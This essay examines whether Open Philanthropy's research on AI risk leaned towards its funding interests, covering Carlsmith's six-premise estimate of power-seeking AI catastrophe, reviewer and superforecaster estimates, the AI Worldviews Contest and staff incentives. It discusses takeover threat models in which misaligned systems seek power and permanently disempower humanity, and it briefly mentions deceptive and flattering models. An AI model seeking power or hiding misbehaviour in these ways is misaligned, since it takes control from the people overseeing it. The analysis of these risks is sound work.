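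A question's threshold can also favour one answer. The team's example question was whether transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving by 2036, and Karnofsky had put the chance at 10% or more. Forecasters who put the chance at 10% or at 70% would both answer yes. To answer no, a forecaster has to be more than 90% sure that it will not happen, and few careful people are that sure of anything about AI. The question suits a funder that would act on a 10% chance, but it was likely to get the answer that supported the existing programme.

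Carlsmith's definition had the opposite effect. He asked only about existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He chose 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. His final number is smaller because the question leaves out people who misuse AI, misaligned systems that do not seek power, and anything that happens after 2070.

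He then split the question into six premises. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply them.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
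|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
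| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a point or two for power-seeking scenarios that did not fit the premises. He didn't claim much precision. When he put low and high estimates into every row, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In the invented grant example, the funder's decision changed at 2%, which is inside both ranges.

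The format's great advantage is that readers can change a row. The first premise draws partly on Open Philanthropy's other investigations, so any error in its timelines carries over into its risk estimate. A reader who gives that premise a 30% chance gets a total of 2.4%, and one who gives it 95% gets 7.5%. Readers who object to the choice of rows can't adjust the estimate as easily.

### Whether six steps push the total down

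Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded, objected to that choice in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, which pulls each probability towards 50%. The overall probability of an argument with n steps then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell between the two.

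Another way to go wrong is to forget that the steps are connected. Suppose that an argument has three steps, and that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. If it is careless, each step has a 90% chance of coming true, and if it is careful, each has a 10% chance. To somebody who doesn't know which world this is, every step looks like 50%, and multiplying them gives 12.5%. The right answer is much higher:

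0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps have come true. Someone who learns that the first step has come true should suspect that the world is careless and raise the second step to 82%. If the second also comes true, they should raise the third to 89%. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is again 36.5%. Splitting up an argument is therefore safe only if the later probabilities rise enough, and people are bad at imagining that they have already been surprised several times.

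Carlsmith described both problems in the report. He added a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter, because, as he admitted, he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also argued that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. His example, in reply to Soares, was a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Treating that as a single step would hide how unlikely it is.

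Soares agreed that some arguments are like this, but said that survival might be one of them. Humanity may need enough time to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, figures he offered only as an illustration, humanity survives 22.5% of the time. Carlsmith replied that it might survive without all three. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, objected to the framing, like Soares. He thought that asking how a catastrophe might happen leads people to picture one dangerous system, when the harder task is to reach a state in which no developer anywhere deploys one.

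Soares and Lifland are right about the direction of the bias, but the bias probably explains only a small part of their disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares's own quick estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, a difference of eight percentage points. He and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart on the three-step version, so most of that gap must come from what they believe about AI.

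Carlsmith gave the fifth premise a probability of only 40%, even in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising the figure for this reason. Raising it to 78% and changing nothing else would double his overall estimate to 10%. In May 2022 he announced that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, though he did not attribute the change to any one premise.

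The six-step format tends to produce low estimates. A funder that wanted a frightening number would hardly have chosen it, so the format counts against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy's interest in a large AI programme shaped the estimate. A fear of looking alarmist would explain the choice better. But Carlsmith published the method's weaknesses along with the result, which someone who had chosen the method to get a low number would not have done.

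### Finishing and publishing

Selective publication can mislead even if every report is sound. Suppose five analysts honestly estimate a risk at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which averages 6%. If the funder publishes only the three highest estimates, readers see an average of 9%.

There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy withheld a low estimate, and it did publish Carlsmith's 5%. Outsiders can also check a little of the record. In 2020, Karnofsky reported that three write-ups on AI timelines were at a late stage. He aimed to finish them but did not promise that they would be "public-ready". Three reports on timelines appeared later that year and in 2021, but he had not given titles, so outsiders cannot be sure they are the same three. Publishing a list of titles when the work began would have settled this with almost no effort.

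Progress was slow, so the team also ran short of time and set aside its questions other than those about timelines. The reason was innocent, but it left the questions about size and timing with the most complete answers.

### The case for letting the funder choose

The people who spend the money know which uncertainties would change a decision. On the 2036 question, for example, Karnofsky wrote that AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority, if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible. An outside academic would not have known that this date mattered, and might not have taken on such a cross-disciplinary question anyway. Carlsmith valued having "such a direct path from research to concrete impact", which few university researchers have.

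This is a strong argument for involving the funder in choosing the questions, but a weaker one for letting the funder choose alone, because a funder that knows which answers would cut a budget can avoid the questions that might produce them. Karnofsky's remark also shows that even a very unwelcome answer about timelines would have reduced the programme's priority without ending it.

### A check for readers

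Before opening the reports, a reader can list the questions whose answers could lead the funder to cut its AI budget, and note which answers would do so. It matters that the list comes first, because every research programme leaves many questions unasked and a critic who starts with the reports can always find a gap. Muehlhauser's 2017 list and Karnofsky's 2016 reservations are good starting points, because the funder's own staff wrote them before the worldview team existed.

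| Question | Answer that would cut the budget | What staff published |
|---|---|---|
| Will transformative AI come within decades? | Almost certainly not | Several long reports |
| Would it cause a catastrophe? | Very unlikely | Long reports, including Carlsmith's six premises |
| Do grants reduce the risk? | Hardly at all | Karnofsky's 2016 argument and essays on possible solutions |
| Do grants speed up AI? | Enough to cancel the benefit | No dedicated piece in the 2024 list |
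| Would others pay for the work anyway? | Mostly yes | A discussion in Karnofsky's 2016 case |
| Does AI do more good per dollar than other causes? | No | Muehlhauser's question and Cotra's ranking |

A question counts as asked only if the author seriously considered the unwelcome answer and gave readers enough to test it. The first two rows do well by that standard, and the fourth does worst. A gap doesn't prove bias, since some of these questions may be too hard to answer usefully. But a reader can fill each gap with a pessimistic guess and check whether the budget still makes sense. For example, someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate but thinks grants reduce the risk by only a fifth as much as the funder assumes should value those grants as if the risk were 1%.

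## Check who reviewed and judged the work

Few people will check a long report premise by premise, so most readers rely on other people's judgments of it. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and published twelve of the reviews. It also paid a forecasting company to collect 21 more, and in 2023 it ran an essay contest for challenges to its beliefs about AI. Many of these people disagreed sharply with its staff, and most of what they wrote is public. But Open Philanthropy itself did much of the work of choosing the reviewers, combining their numbers and deciding whether their objections justified a change of mind.

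### The twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews, and its published list doesn't explain how it chose the reviewers. Ten reviews appeared first, and Carlsmith added Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. Two reviewers stayed anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

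According to the instructions at the top of Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), reviewers answered a set of questions, gave rough probabilities, and emailed the result to an Open Philanthropy address. The address evidently belonged to Beckstead, who had led the worldview work. By default he shared the answers with Carlsmith, the report's author, though reviewers could also send him private comments. A colleague of the author therefore collected the reviews, and no outsider could reject the report, whereas at an academic journal an editor with no part in the paper picks the referees and can reject it.

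Carlsmith published his replies inside the reviewers' own documents, and some of the exchanges are substantial. Aschenbrenner argued that competition would keep a dangerous AI system in check, as it does with powerful countries and with companies such as Amazon. Carlsmith answered that competition among humans has not stopped them from collectively disempowering chimpanzees. Readers can compare the two arguments directly, although the format usually gives the author the last word.

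Like Carlsmith, the reviewers estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He had put it at 5%.

| Reviewer | Overall estimate | A main point of the review |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts that humanity would lose power permanently |
| Anonymous 2 | below 0.001% | Human misuse of AI may give early warnings that lead to corrections |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | AI will take longer, and selecting systems that don't seek power may be easy |
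| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Rival systems and other technology would make correction fairly easy |
| David Wallace | 2% | Learning to build such systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | Early warnings would prevent the largest failures |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Large failures are somewhat easier to avoid |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | The report says too little about decision-makers' biases |
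| Ben Levinstein | 12% | The balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI needs more attention |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | The report underrates the problem of having many developers |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | AI will probably come by about 2030, and the world will respond badly |
| Nate Soares | above 77% | People would respond incompetently even to clear warnings |

The reviewers' highest estimate is nearly four million times their lowest, which suggests that Open Philanthropy didn't choose reviewers who would simply endorse its analyst's number.

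The list does not give the named reviewers' affiliations or show which of them Open Philanthropy had paid or funded. Other sources show a few ties. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had received grants of $500,000 and $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy. Aschenbrenner later joined the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where Beckstead also worked. Thorstad used to work at the Global Priorities Institute, a research group closely associated with longtermism, according to the 2025 forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*. He also co-edited a 2025 book with a chapter by Carlsmith (*Carlsmith CV*).

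These ties don't predict the reviewers' conclusions well. Soares gave the highest estimate, Thorstad the lowest, and Aschenbrenner one of the lower ones. But the ties do suggest that Open Philanthropy recruited partly from circles that already took the subject seriously.

Some of that selection would have happened no matter who sent the invitations. Thorstad has described a journal editor who rejected one of his critical papers partly because publishing it might lend legitimacy to the arguments it criticised. Someone with that attitude is unlikely to spend days on a report about AI takeover. So the sceptics on the list are probably more patient with the subject than a typical sceptical academic, and readers can't tell from the list how many others would have dismissed it outright.

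### What the reviewers thought depends on the average

If Soares's estimate is counted as 77%, the mean of the twelve estimates is about 17%, more than three times Carlsmith's 5%. The median is about 2.8%, a little over half of Carlsmith's figure. Open Philanthropy could therefore have truthfully reported either that its reviewers thought the risk was much higher than Carlsmith did or that they thought it was much lower.

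A third method, common among forecasters, is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability to odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. This makes it sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.0001%, which hardly affects an ordinary mean.

| Reviewers counted | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 17% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
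| The first ten to appear | 16% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Without Soares and Kokotajlo | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 20% | 6.3% | 7.4% |

Leaving out two people and choosing a method can produce a risk estimate anywhere from 0.4% to 20%. In the earlier invented example, a grant was worth funding if the risk was at least 2%. The grant would be worth ten times the funder's threshold at 20% and a fifth of it at 0.4%.

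The mean is a reasonable choice for a funder that thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right and wants to know the expected damage. But it gives a few pessimists a lot of influence. Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates make up about 70% of the total. Adding another reviewer who agreed with Soares would raise the mean by almost five percentage points, while adding one who agreed with Thorstad would lower it by just over one. The median is steadier but doesn't reflect how extreme the high estimates are, which matters if the pessimists might be right.

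The reviewers had also all read the same argument and answered questions about the same premises, so their estimates were not fully independent. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland warned that the report's framing could push down both Carlsmith's estimates and the reviewers'. If he is right, no method of averaging the estimates will remove the error.

The estimates for individual premises are more useful than any average, because a reader with an opinion on a premise can see which reviewers to take seriously. For the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, estimates ranged from 0.1% (Thorstad) to 80% (Anonymous 1), and Soares gave 95% to a similar claim that assumed only the first premise. For the fifth, that the damage would grow until humanity permanently lost power, Aschenbrenner gave 20% and Kokotajlo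 95%.

### The superforecasters' review

A second group of reviewers came from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy's *Good Judgment Inc* lists $231,000 for this review, along with $75,500 for COVID-19 forecasts and $150,000 for forecasts about H5N1 bird flu. Good Judgment therefore had a reason to please a repeat customer. But the company, not Carlsmith or his colleagues, recruited the forecasters, and they were quite critical of the report.

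In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, wrote reviews independently. Other superforecasters then joined them on a shared platform, where they could question each other and revise their answers. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round and took the median of everyone's most recent forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Final round, May 2023 |
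|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the systems is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
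| Overall probability as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six rows | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the first half of the argument was more likely than Carlsmith did. Their final probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, while his multiply to 21%. They expected such systems to be feasible, tempting and hard to make safe, but thought people would probably contain the damage. Their lower probability for the fifth premise alone reduces their overall product by a factor of eight relative to his.

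The gap between the superforecasters' 40% and Carlsmith's 95% in the sixth row matters less than it seems to. Carlsmith saw the row as largely a question of ethics, and a good forecasting record doesn't give anyone much authority on ethics. Using his 95% would raise the product of the superforecasters' estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' stated 1% is about five times the product of their final probabilities for the premises. This is partly because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument and give the steps 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, which suggests 25% overall, but each person's product is 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median is 9%. The error can go in either direction. In the 2022 round, the superforecasters' stated median was lower than the product of their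 probabilities for the premises, and in 2023 it was higher.

Some forecasters also gave answers that did not fit together. One AI expert's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but the same person gave an overall risk of 15%. Another forecaster gave the overall risk as "20% or around 0%". Because Soares had objected to arguments with many steps, the survey also asked whether the product of each person's probabilities differed from their direct estimate. But when someone's two answers differ by a factor of almost 40, it is hard to know whether they distrusted the method or misread the question. Some of the forecasters whose answers are summarised in the final 1% may have been answering different questions.

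### A different question gave 6%

Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, the superforecasters also estimated a 6% chance that losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future potential by 2200.

Much of the apparent gap between the 6% and their own 1% comes from the wording. The 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, and they gave that only a 40% chance by 2070. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. The remaining difference is fairly easy to reconcile, because the question also allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and does not require it to follow the six premises.

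Carlsmith and the superforecasters are also closer on conditional forecasts. If his first premise is true, the probabilities of his remaining five multiply to 7.9%. That is not far from the group's 6%, although he set an earlier deadline and defined the systems differently. A funder could accurately say that superforecasters put the risk at a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate, or that they gave a similar number on a related question.

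The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070 but gave the systems in Carlsmith's report an 80% chance. Carlsmith noted that both can be true, because AGI is the more demanding standard, but he wondered whether the definitions justified such a wide gap. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that "a forecast is only as good as the question behind it". Carlsmith wrote the questions about his report, so hiring outside forecasters made only the answers independent.

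### The author's edits and his response

Carlsmith changed some entries in the public table of the 2022 forecasts after discussing the changes with Good Judgment. One forecaster had given two sets of answers under two definitions of "strategic awareness", the understanding an AI system would need to see what it could gain from power. Carlsmith averaged the two sets because they were distorting the median. Another forecaster's original data showed 0.01% on several questions. Carlsmith thought that person's written review called for different entries, so he replaced the figure with phrases such as "Well below .5%", which do not count towards the median.

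An author should not normally edit his critics' numbers. But this author disclosed the changes, and readers can test the second one. Restoring 0.01% as that forecaster's overall estimate lowers the group's median from 0.25% (rounded to 0.3% in the table) to 0.2%. The changes would not affect the 1%, which came from the later round on Good Judgment's platform. Good Judgment could have avoided this concern by making the corrections itself.

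Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. He said the reviews' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much to trust bare numbers on distant questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

He weakened the first of these reasons himself by suggesting that much of the skill in forecasting may lie in judging how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to put into an argument. If so, a reviewer who writes an unpersuasive review can still give a good forecast.

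The last reason is sound but has a limit, which Carlsmith also recognised. Someone who would have become more worried after a high number must become at least slightly less worried after a low one. Suppose he had started at 10%, thought there was a 70% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than he did, and would have moved to 13% if they had not. His two possible revised estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 10%:

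0.7 × (revised estimate if they are lower) + 0.3 × 13% = 10%

revised estimate if they are lower = 8.7%

A result that Carlsmith mostly expected justifies only a small revision. But he acknowledged that he had not written down a prediction before seeing the results. He thought he would have expected lower numbers, and he may well be right, but outsiders can't check. Without a written prediction, an analyst can discount almost any criticism by saying that he expected it.

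### The AI Worldviews Contest

The reviewers had answered questions about a single report. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy invited anyone to challenge its broader beliefs about AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered six prizes totaling $225,000 for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, assuming it arrived by 2070.

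The judges worked for Open Philanthropy. The *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* allowed both employees and contractors on the panel and made the organisation's decisions final. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the remaining third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The rules also disqualified entries that disparaged Open Philanthropy or damaged its reputation. This was probably standard legal wording, and nothing in the list of winners suggests that it protected the organisation's views from criticism, but it was still odd for this contest because the best possible entry might have shown that Open Philanthropy had wasted a lot of money.

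Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not write to suit one person's opinions. As a result, outsiders could not check whether any judge managed AI grants. The panel did include people from the global health side of the organisation, who had less reason to defend the AI budget.

Schukraft and Favaloro published the panel's range of beliefs. Judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, and the chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070 between about 5% and 50%. The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report held an even wider range of views on the second question. Dividing each reviewer's overall estimate by their probability for the first premise gives a rough equivalent of the judges' estimates. Five of the twelve results are below 5% and two are above 50%. The comparison is loose because the definitions and deadlines differ, but on these numbers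 seven of the twelve reviewers fell outside the panel's range.

Thorstad, the most sceptical reviewer, asked Open Philanthropy to consider a broader panel. He thought effective altruists held strong and unusual views on AI, and that the contest would be more credible with judges who represented the whole field. He said a foundation awarding a scientific prize would ordinarily put no more than one or two of its own people on the panel.

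Jason Schukraft replied that he also worried about groupthink, and that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges. It decided against them because the contest was supposed to update its own thinking, and "it's harder for an outside judge to represent our point of view." Another commenter defended this decision, saying that if the panel included a social conservative, an essay might win with arguments that appealed to that judge but did not convince Open Philanthropy, which would then learn nothing from the essay.

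Schukraft is right that the contest measured whether essays changed the staff's minds, which only the staff could report. But Thorstad was asking whether the essays should have changed their minds, and a panel that shares the organisation's assumptions is badly placed to judge that. Schukraft himself feared that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview because they were less familiar with that person's style and standards of argument. An outsider on the panel could have caught some of those points even without deciding the prizes.

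An earlier and much larger contest included an outside check on the funder's judgment. Beckstead launched it at the Future Fund in 2022, with prizes of up to $1.5 million. He conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. The fund's own staff would judge the entries, but superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment would independently review a selection of the most popular ones. If they thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of its largest prizes, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000, even if its own opinion hadn't changed.

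The outside jury was an imperfect safeguard, since an unpopular essay might never have reached it. Nobody found out how well it worked, because FTX went bankrupt before the fund paid any prizes. Open Philanthropy presented its contest as the successor to Beckstead's, but ran it without the outside jury.

### The winners and what they changed

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries for its AI worldviews contest. Schukraft (2023) named six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, most of whom argued that AI would come later or be less dangerous than the staff thought. Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI in the next 30 years, and the other argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to suddenly escape their training as they become more capable.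 Another winner put the chance that AI systems would be deceptive by default below 1%.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for the XPT, its 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but by the time it awarded the prize, it had recommended grants for FRI's later work.

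Between its prize money and the $231,000 for the superforecasters, Open Philanthropy committed over half a million dollars to work that mostly found the risk to be lower than its staff believed. That finding weakens the case for its large AI programme, and a funder that wanted only flattery would not have spent its prize money this way.

But the winning entries are weak evidence of what the judges came to believe. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, Schukraft answered that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton." He said the organisation had looked for the best challenges to its views, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. Other readers had already taken the list as a sign that Open Philanthropy was less worried, and one was upset that it seemed to be losing interest in the danger just as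 it became urgent.

Schukraft's explanation makes sense, and the judges said they liked some essays whose conclusions they rejected. But it is hard to reconcile with the scoring, which gave two-thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs. Perhaps the best entries changed those beliefs only slightly, or changed the range of possibilities a judge considered without moving the central estimate. The announcement didn't include the judges' estimates from before and after the contest. Publishing them anonymously would have settled the question.

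### Two readings of the same record

On the generous reading, the organisation took its critics seriously. It published reviews from one person who put the risk at 0.00002% and another who put it above 77%. Its analyst answered objections at length and disclosed his own changes to the data. Schukraft was also taking part in a separate project to work through disagreements about AI risk. This was probably the exercise described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, which brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI in April and May 2023.

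A suspicious reading is that Open Philanthropy paid for criticism and then decided for itself what it was worth. Thorstad recalled that not all the academic reviews it commissioned were enthusiastic and that "there wasn't always action taken on those reviews". A contributor to *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* similarly complained that effective altruists in general gain little by soliciting serious criticism if they then mostly ignore it. Pessimists have objected too. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that an organisation can tolerate dissent while acting on other beliefs.

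Reviews of Davidson's work partly support this reading. Two of the academic economists who reviewed his report on explosive growth, Ben Jones and Dietrich Vollrath, thought such growth was much less likely than he did. Vollrath put the probability at "Like 0% low". Davidson published replies explaining why he still disagreed, and pointed out that Jones had also praised the report as balanced and clear. After looking into the evidence and arguments behind his claim that this could be the most important century, Karnofsky wrote that he believed it more strongly than before.

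Beckstead's contest also suggests that the reviews did little to change insiders' minds. He thought the reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees but would not have won any of the large prizes. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to above 10% in 2022, although seven of the twelve reviewers had given estimates below 5%. None of this proves that anyone ignored a good objection, since AI was advancing quickly and the reviewers may have been wrong.

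Suspicious readers also ask too much if they expect a funder to obey its reviewers. Adopting the mean of the twelve reviewers' estimates would have tripled Carlsmith's estimate, and adopting the median would have nearly halved it. Somebody has to judge between incompatible criticisms, and if a grantmaker left that decision to its latest review panel, people would argue about who chose the panel instead.

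The generous reading is more convincing about openness, because a published review gives readers arguments they can use whether or not the funder accepts them. Thorstad's objections are just as useful to an outsider even if nobody at Open Philanthropy changed a grant. The suspicious reading is more convincing about control, because staff reading the criticism and keeping their views adds very little to the case for those views. An interested team that judges its own critics can make the same mistake twice, first in the forecast and then in rejecting the objections to it.

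## Check what staff researchers gain or lose

A researcher can believe every sentence of a report that still leans towards the employer's view. This can happen without a manager asking for a particular number, if the employer mostly hires people who already find its concerns plausible or if colleagues who share those concerns comment on the drafts.

### How an honest report can lean

Suppose 100 people are qualified to study AI risk for a funder, and 20 of them think the risk is large. Few people want to spend years on a danger they don't believe in, so 30% of the worried group apply and only 5% of the rest. The funder gets six worried applicants and four unworried ones. Even if it hires from them at random, about 60% of its researchers will be worried, compared with 20% of the qualified people.

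The staff's own accounts suggest a mild version of this at Open Philanthropy. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Cotra said she had been deeply involved in effective altruism since she was 13, and had joined GiveWell after college in 2016 because its staff thought hardest about which charities were best. Before joining Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith had hoped to have time one day to work out his own views on AI. One of his first projects there, during a trial period, was about cage-free eggs. Neither sounds like someone hired for a settled view on AI. But both came from circles that took questions about AI seriously, and Carlsmith's hope to work on them suggests he already thought they mattered.

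Comments on drafts can also add bias, even when every correction is right. Suppose the true risk is 3% and an analyst's draft contains ten errors, five that each raise the estimate by one percentage point and five that each lower it by one. The errors cancel out, so the draft's estimate is correct. Colleagues who expect a high number look harder for errors that lower the estimate, and they find four of those but only two of the errors that raise it. The corrected report still has three errors that raise the estimate and one that lowers it, so it puts the risk at 5%.

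Carlsmith doesn't say who commented on his team's drafts. Cotra says that she and Karnofsky, her manager, argued a great deal about the substance of her work. Before the research began, he had publicly put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%. Most researchers benefit from a manager who argues about the details, but here the keenest critic had also taken a public position.

Cotra's own standard was to be able to give a reasonable reply to sceptics who were more worried than she was and to those who were less worried. That is a good defence against lazy work but a weaker one against shared assumptions, because a researcher can have a reply ready for every objection without finding the one that should change the answer. She noticed something similar in arguments about AI and economic growth, where each camp has a ready explanation for the other's mistakes. People who expect slow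 change point out that every generation expects its new technology to transform growth, while people who expect fast change complain that their critics always assume there will be bottlenecks. Cotra admitted to being partial to the second camp. A team drawn mostly from either camp could dismiss a good objection as a familiar mistake.

### What earned influence

Open Philanthropy's criteria for promoting researchers are not public, but Cotra's account shows that she valued the attention of the people in charge. She says Karnofsky had "a lot of drive and demand for really figuring out timelines", and she thinks that under different leaders the organisation would probably have paid an outside institute to do the work. After he left, that demand "evaporated a little bit at the leadership level".

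By then she was running the technical AI safety grants. She wrote a long memo arguing that the programme should develop its own views about which research would help, and she wanted her managers to argue with her about it. They were sceptical but in effect told her she could do it her way if she liked. She felt lonely and later took four months off. She blames no one for this, and says the remaining leaders were overstretched and knew less about AI than Karnofsky did.

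So disagreement was allowed, but it didn't get much of a response. The memo was about how to choose AI grants rather than whether AI deserved the money, so it is only indirect evidence of how managers would have received an unwelcome forecast. Still, the episode shows how a researcher can be worse off for holding a view even if no one penalises her. Cotra says that she needs to feel connected to an organisation's central decisions and that she tends to conform somewhat to her community's ideals. Someone like that would notice which topics interest her boss even if no one threatened her.

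Cotra also compared working under Karnofsky with working under Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, in 2025. Under Karnofsky she ran her own projects, like a researcher in a professor's laboratory, and he was interested in the results but didn't fit them into a larger plan. Oehlsen needed specific answers and was going to use them. Cotra much preferred this, but it has a drawback for independence, because a researcher whose answer will go straight into a decision knows whom it will disappoint.

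### What a low number would cost

The funder's technical AI safety grants totaled $157 million in 2025. If the funder cut them by 10% because of a forecast, grantees would lose $15.7 million, enough to employ nearly 80 researchers at $200,000 each. The analyst who wrote the forecast would probably know some of those researchers.

When FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people found that grants they had been promised might never arrive, and Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks. A funder that changed its mind about AI could wind its programme down far more gently. But someone who has spent six weeks reading those applications will probably associate a budget cut with the people who would lose their grants.

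A researcher who has spent five years becoming an expert on AI risk also has a lot to lose by concluding that there isn't much of it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that people who expect AI to speed up growth enormously would probably change what they work on if they came to expect a tiny effect.

Some of these pressures push staff towards silence rather than alarm. Wiblin said that the organisation now had opponents searching its publications for embarrassing material, and Cotra replied that it had to be more cautious than many of its grantees because so many projects depended on its funding. She was inclined to say more in public but found that harder while working at the funder.

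### What pulls the other way

Researchers also gain from being right. Open Philanthropy's staff signed their reports, so a bad one would hurt its author's reputation even after they changed jobs. Cotra, rather than her employer, gets the credit for raising subjects early. Wiblin opened the interview by listing seven that she had discussed two and a half years before and that had since become much more prominent, including chatbots that flatter their users and models that learn to hide misbehaviour.

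Staff researchers can more easily earn credit for a correct forecast by raising an alarm, because a warning can come true within two years, but nobody can confirm a forecast of no catastrophe by 2070 until then. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability are fairer in this respect, because a researcher who predicts too early a date can be embarrassed as soon as that date passes.

The staff's own ideals are a stronger counterweight. Carlsmith remembers a dinner with colleagues who made global health grants and felt the weight of a decision that would affect which children lived. It reminded him of "where every dollar that went to my work wasn't going." An analyst who thinks like this has a powerful reason not to exaggerate the risk from AI, and a drug company's statistician has no equally direct one. But this motive only helps analysts correct errors they suspect. Cotra also admitted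 that altruism had never been her whole motivation, and that she had been partly kidding herself about how much the intellectual depth and openness of the work drew her to it.

### What Carlsmith's farewell shows

Carlsmith's account of his seven years at Open Philanthropy is the fullest public description of the team's freedom. He calls the environment "so supportive of genuine inquiry" and thanks the organization for accommodating his independent writing. He did most of that writing outside working hours, but it still took time and energy from his job.

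He also showed the post to the communications staff of both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. He doesn't say whether either asked for changes. A cautious press office would probably have objected to much of the text. For example, he puts the chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that.

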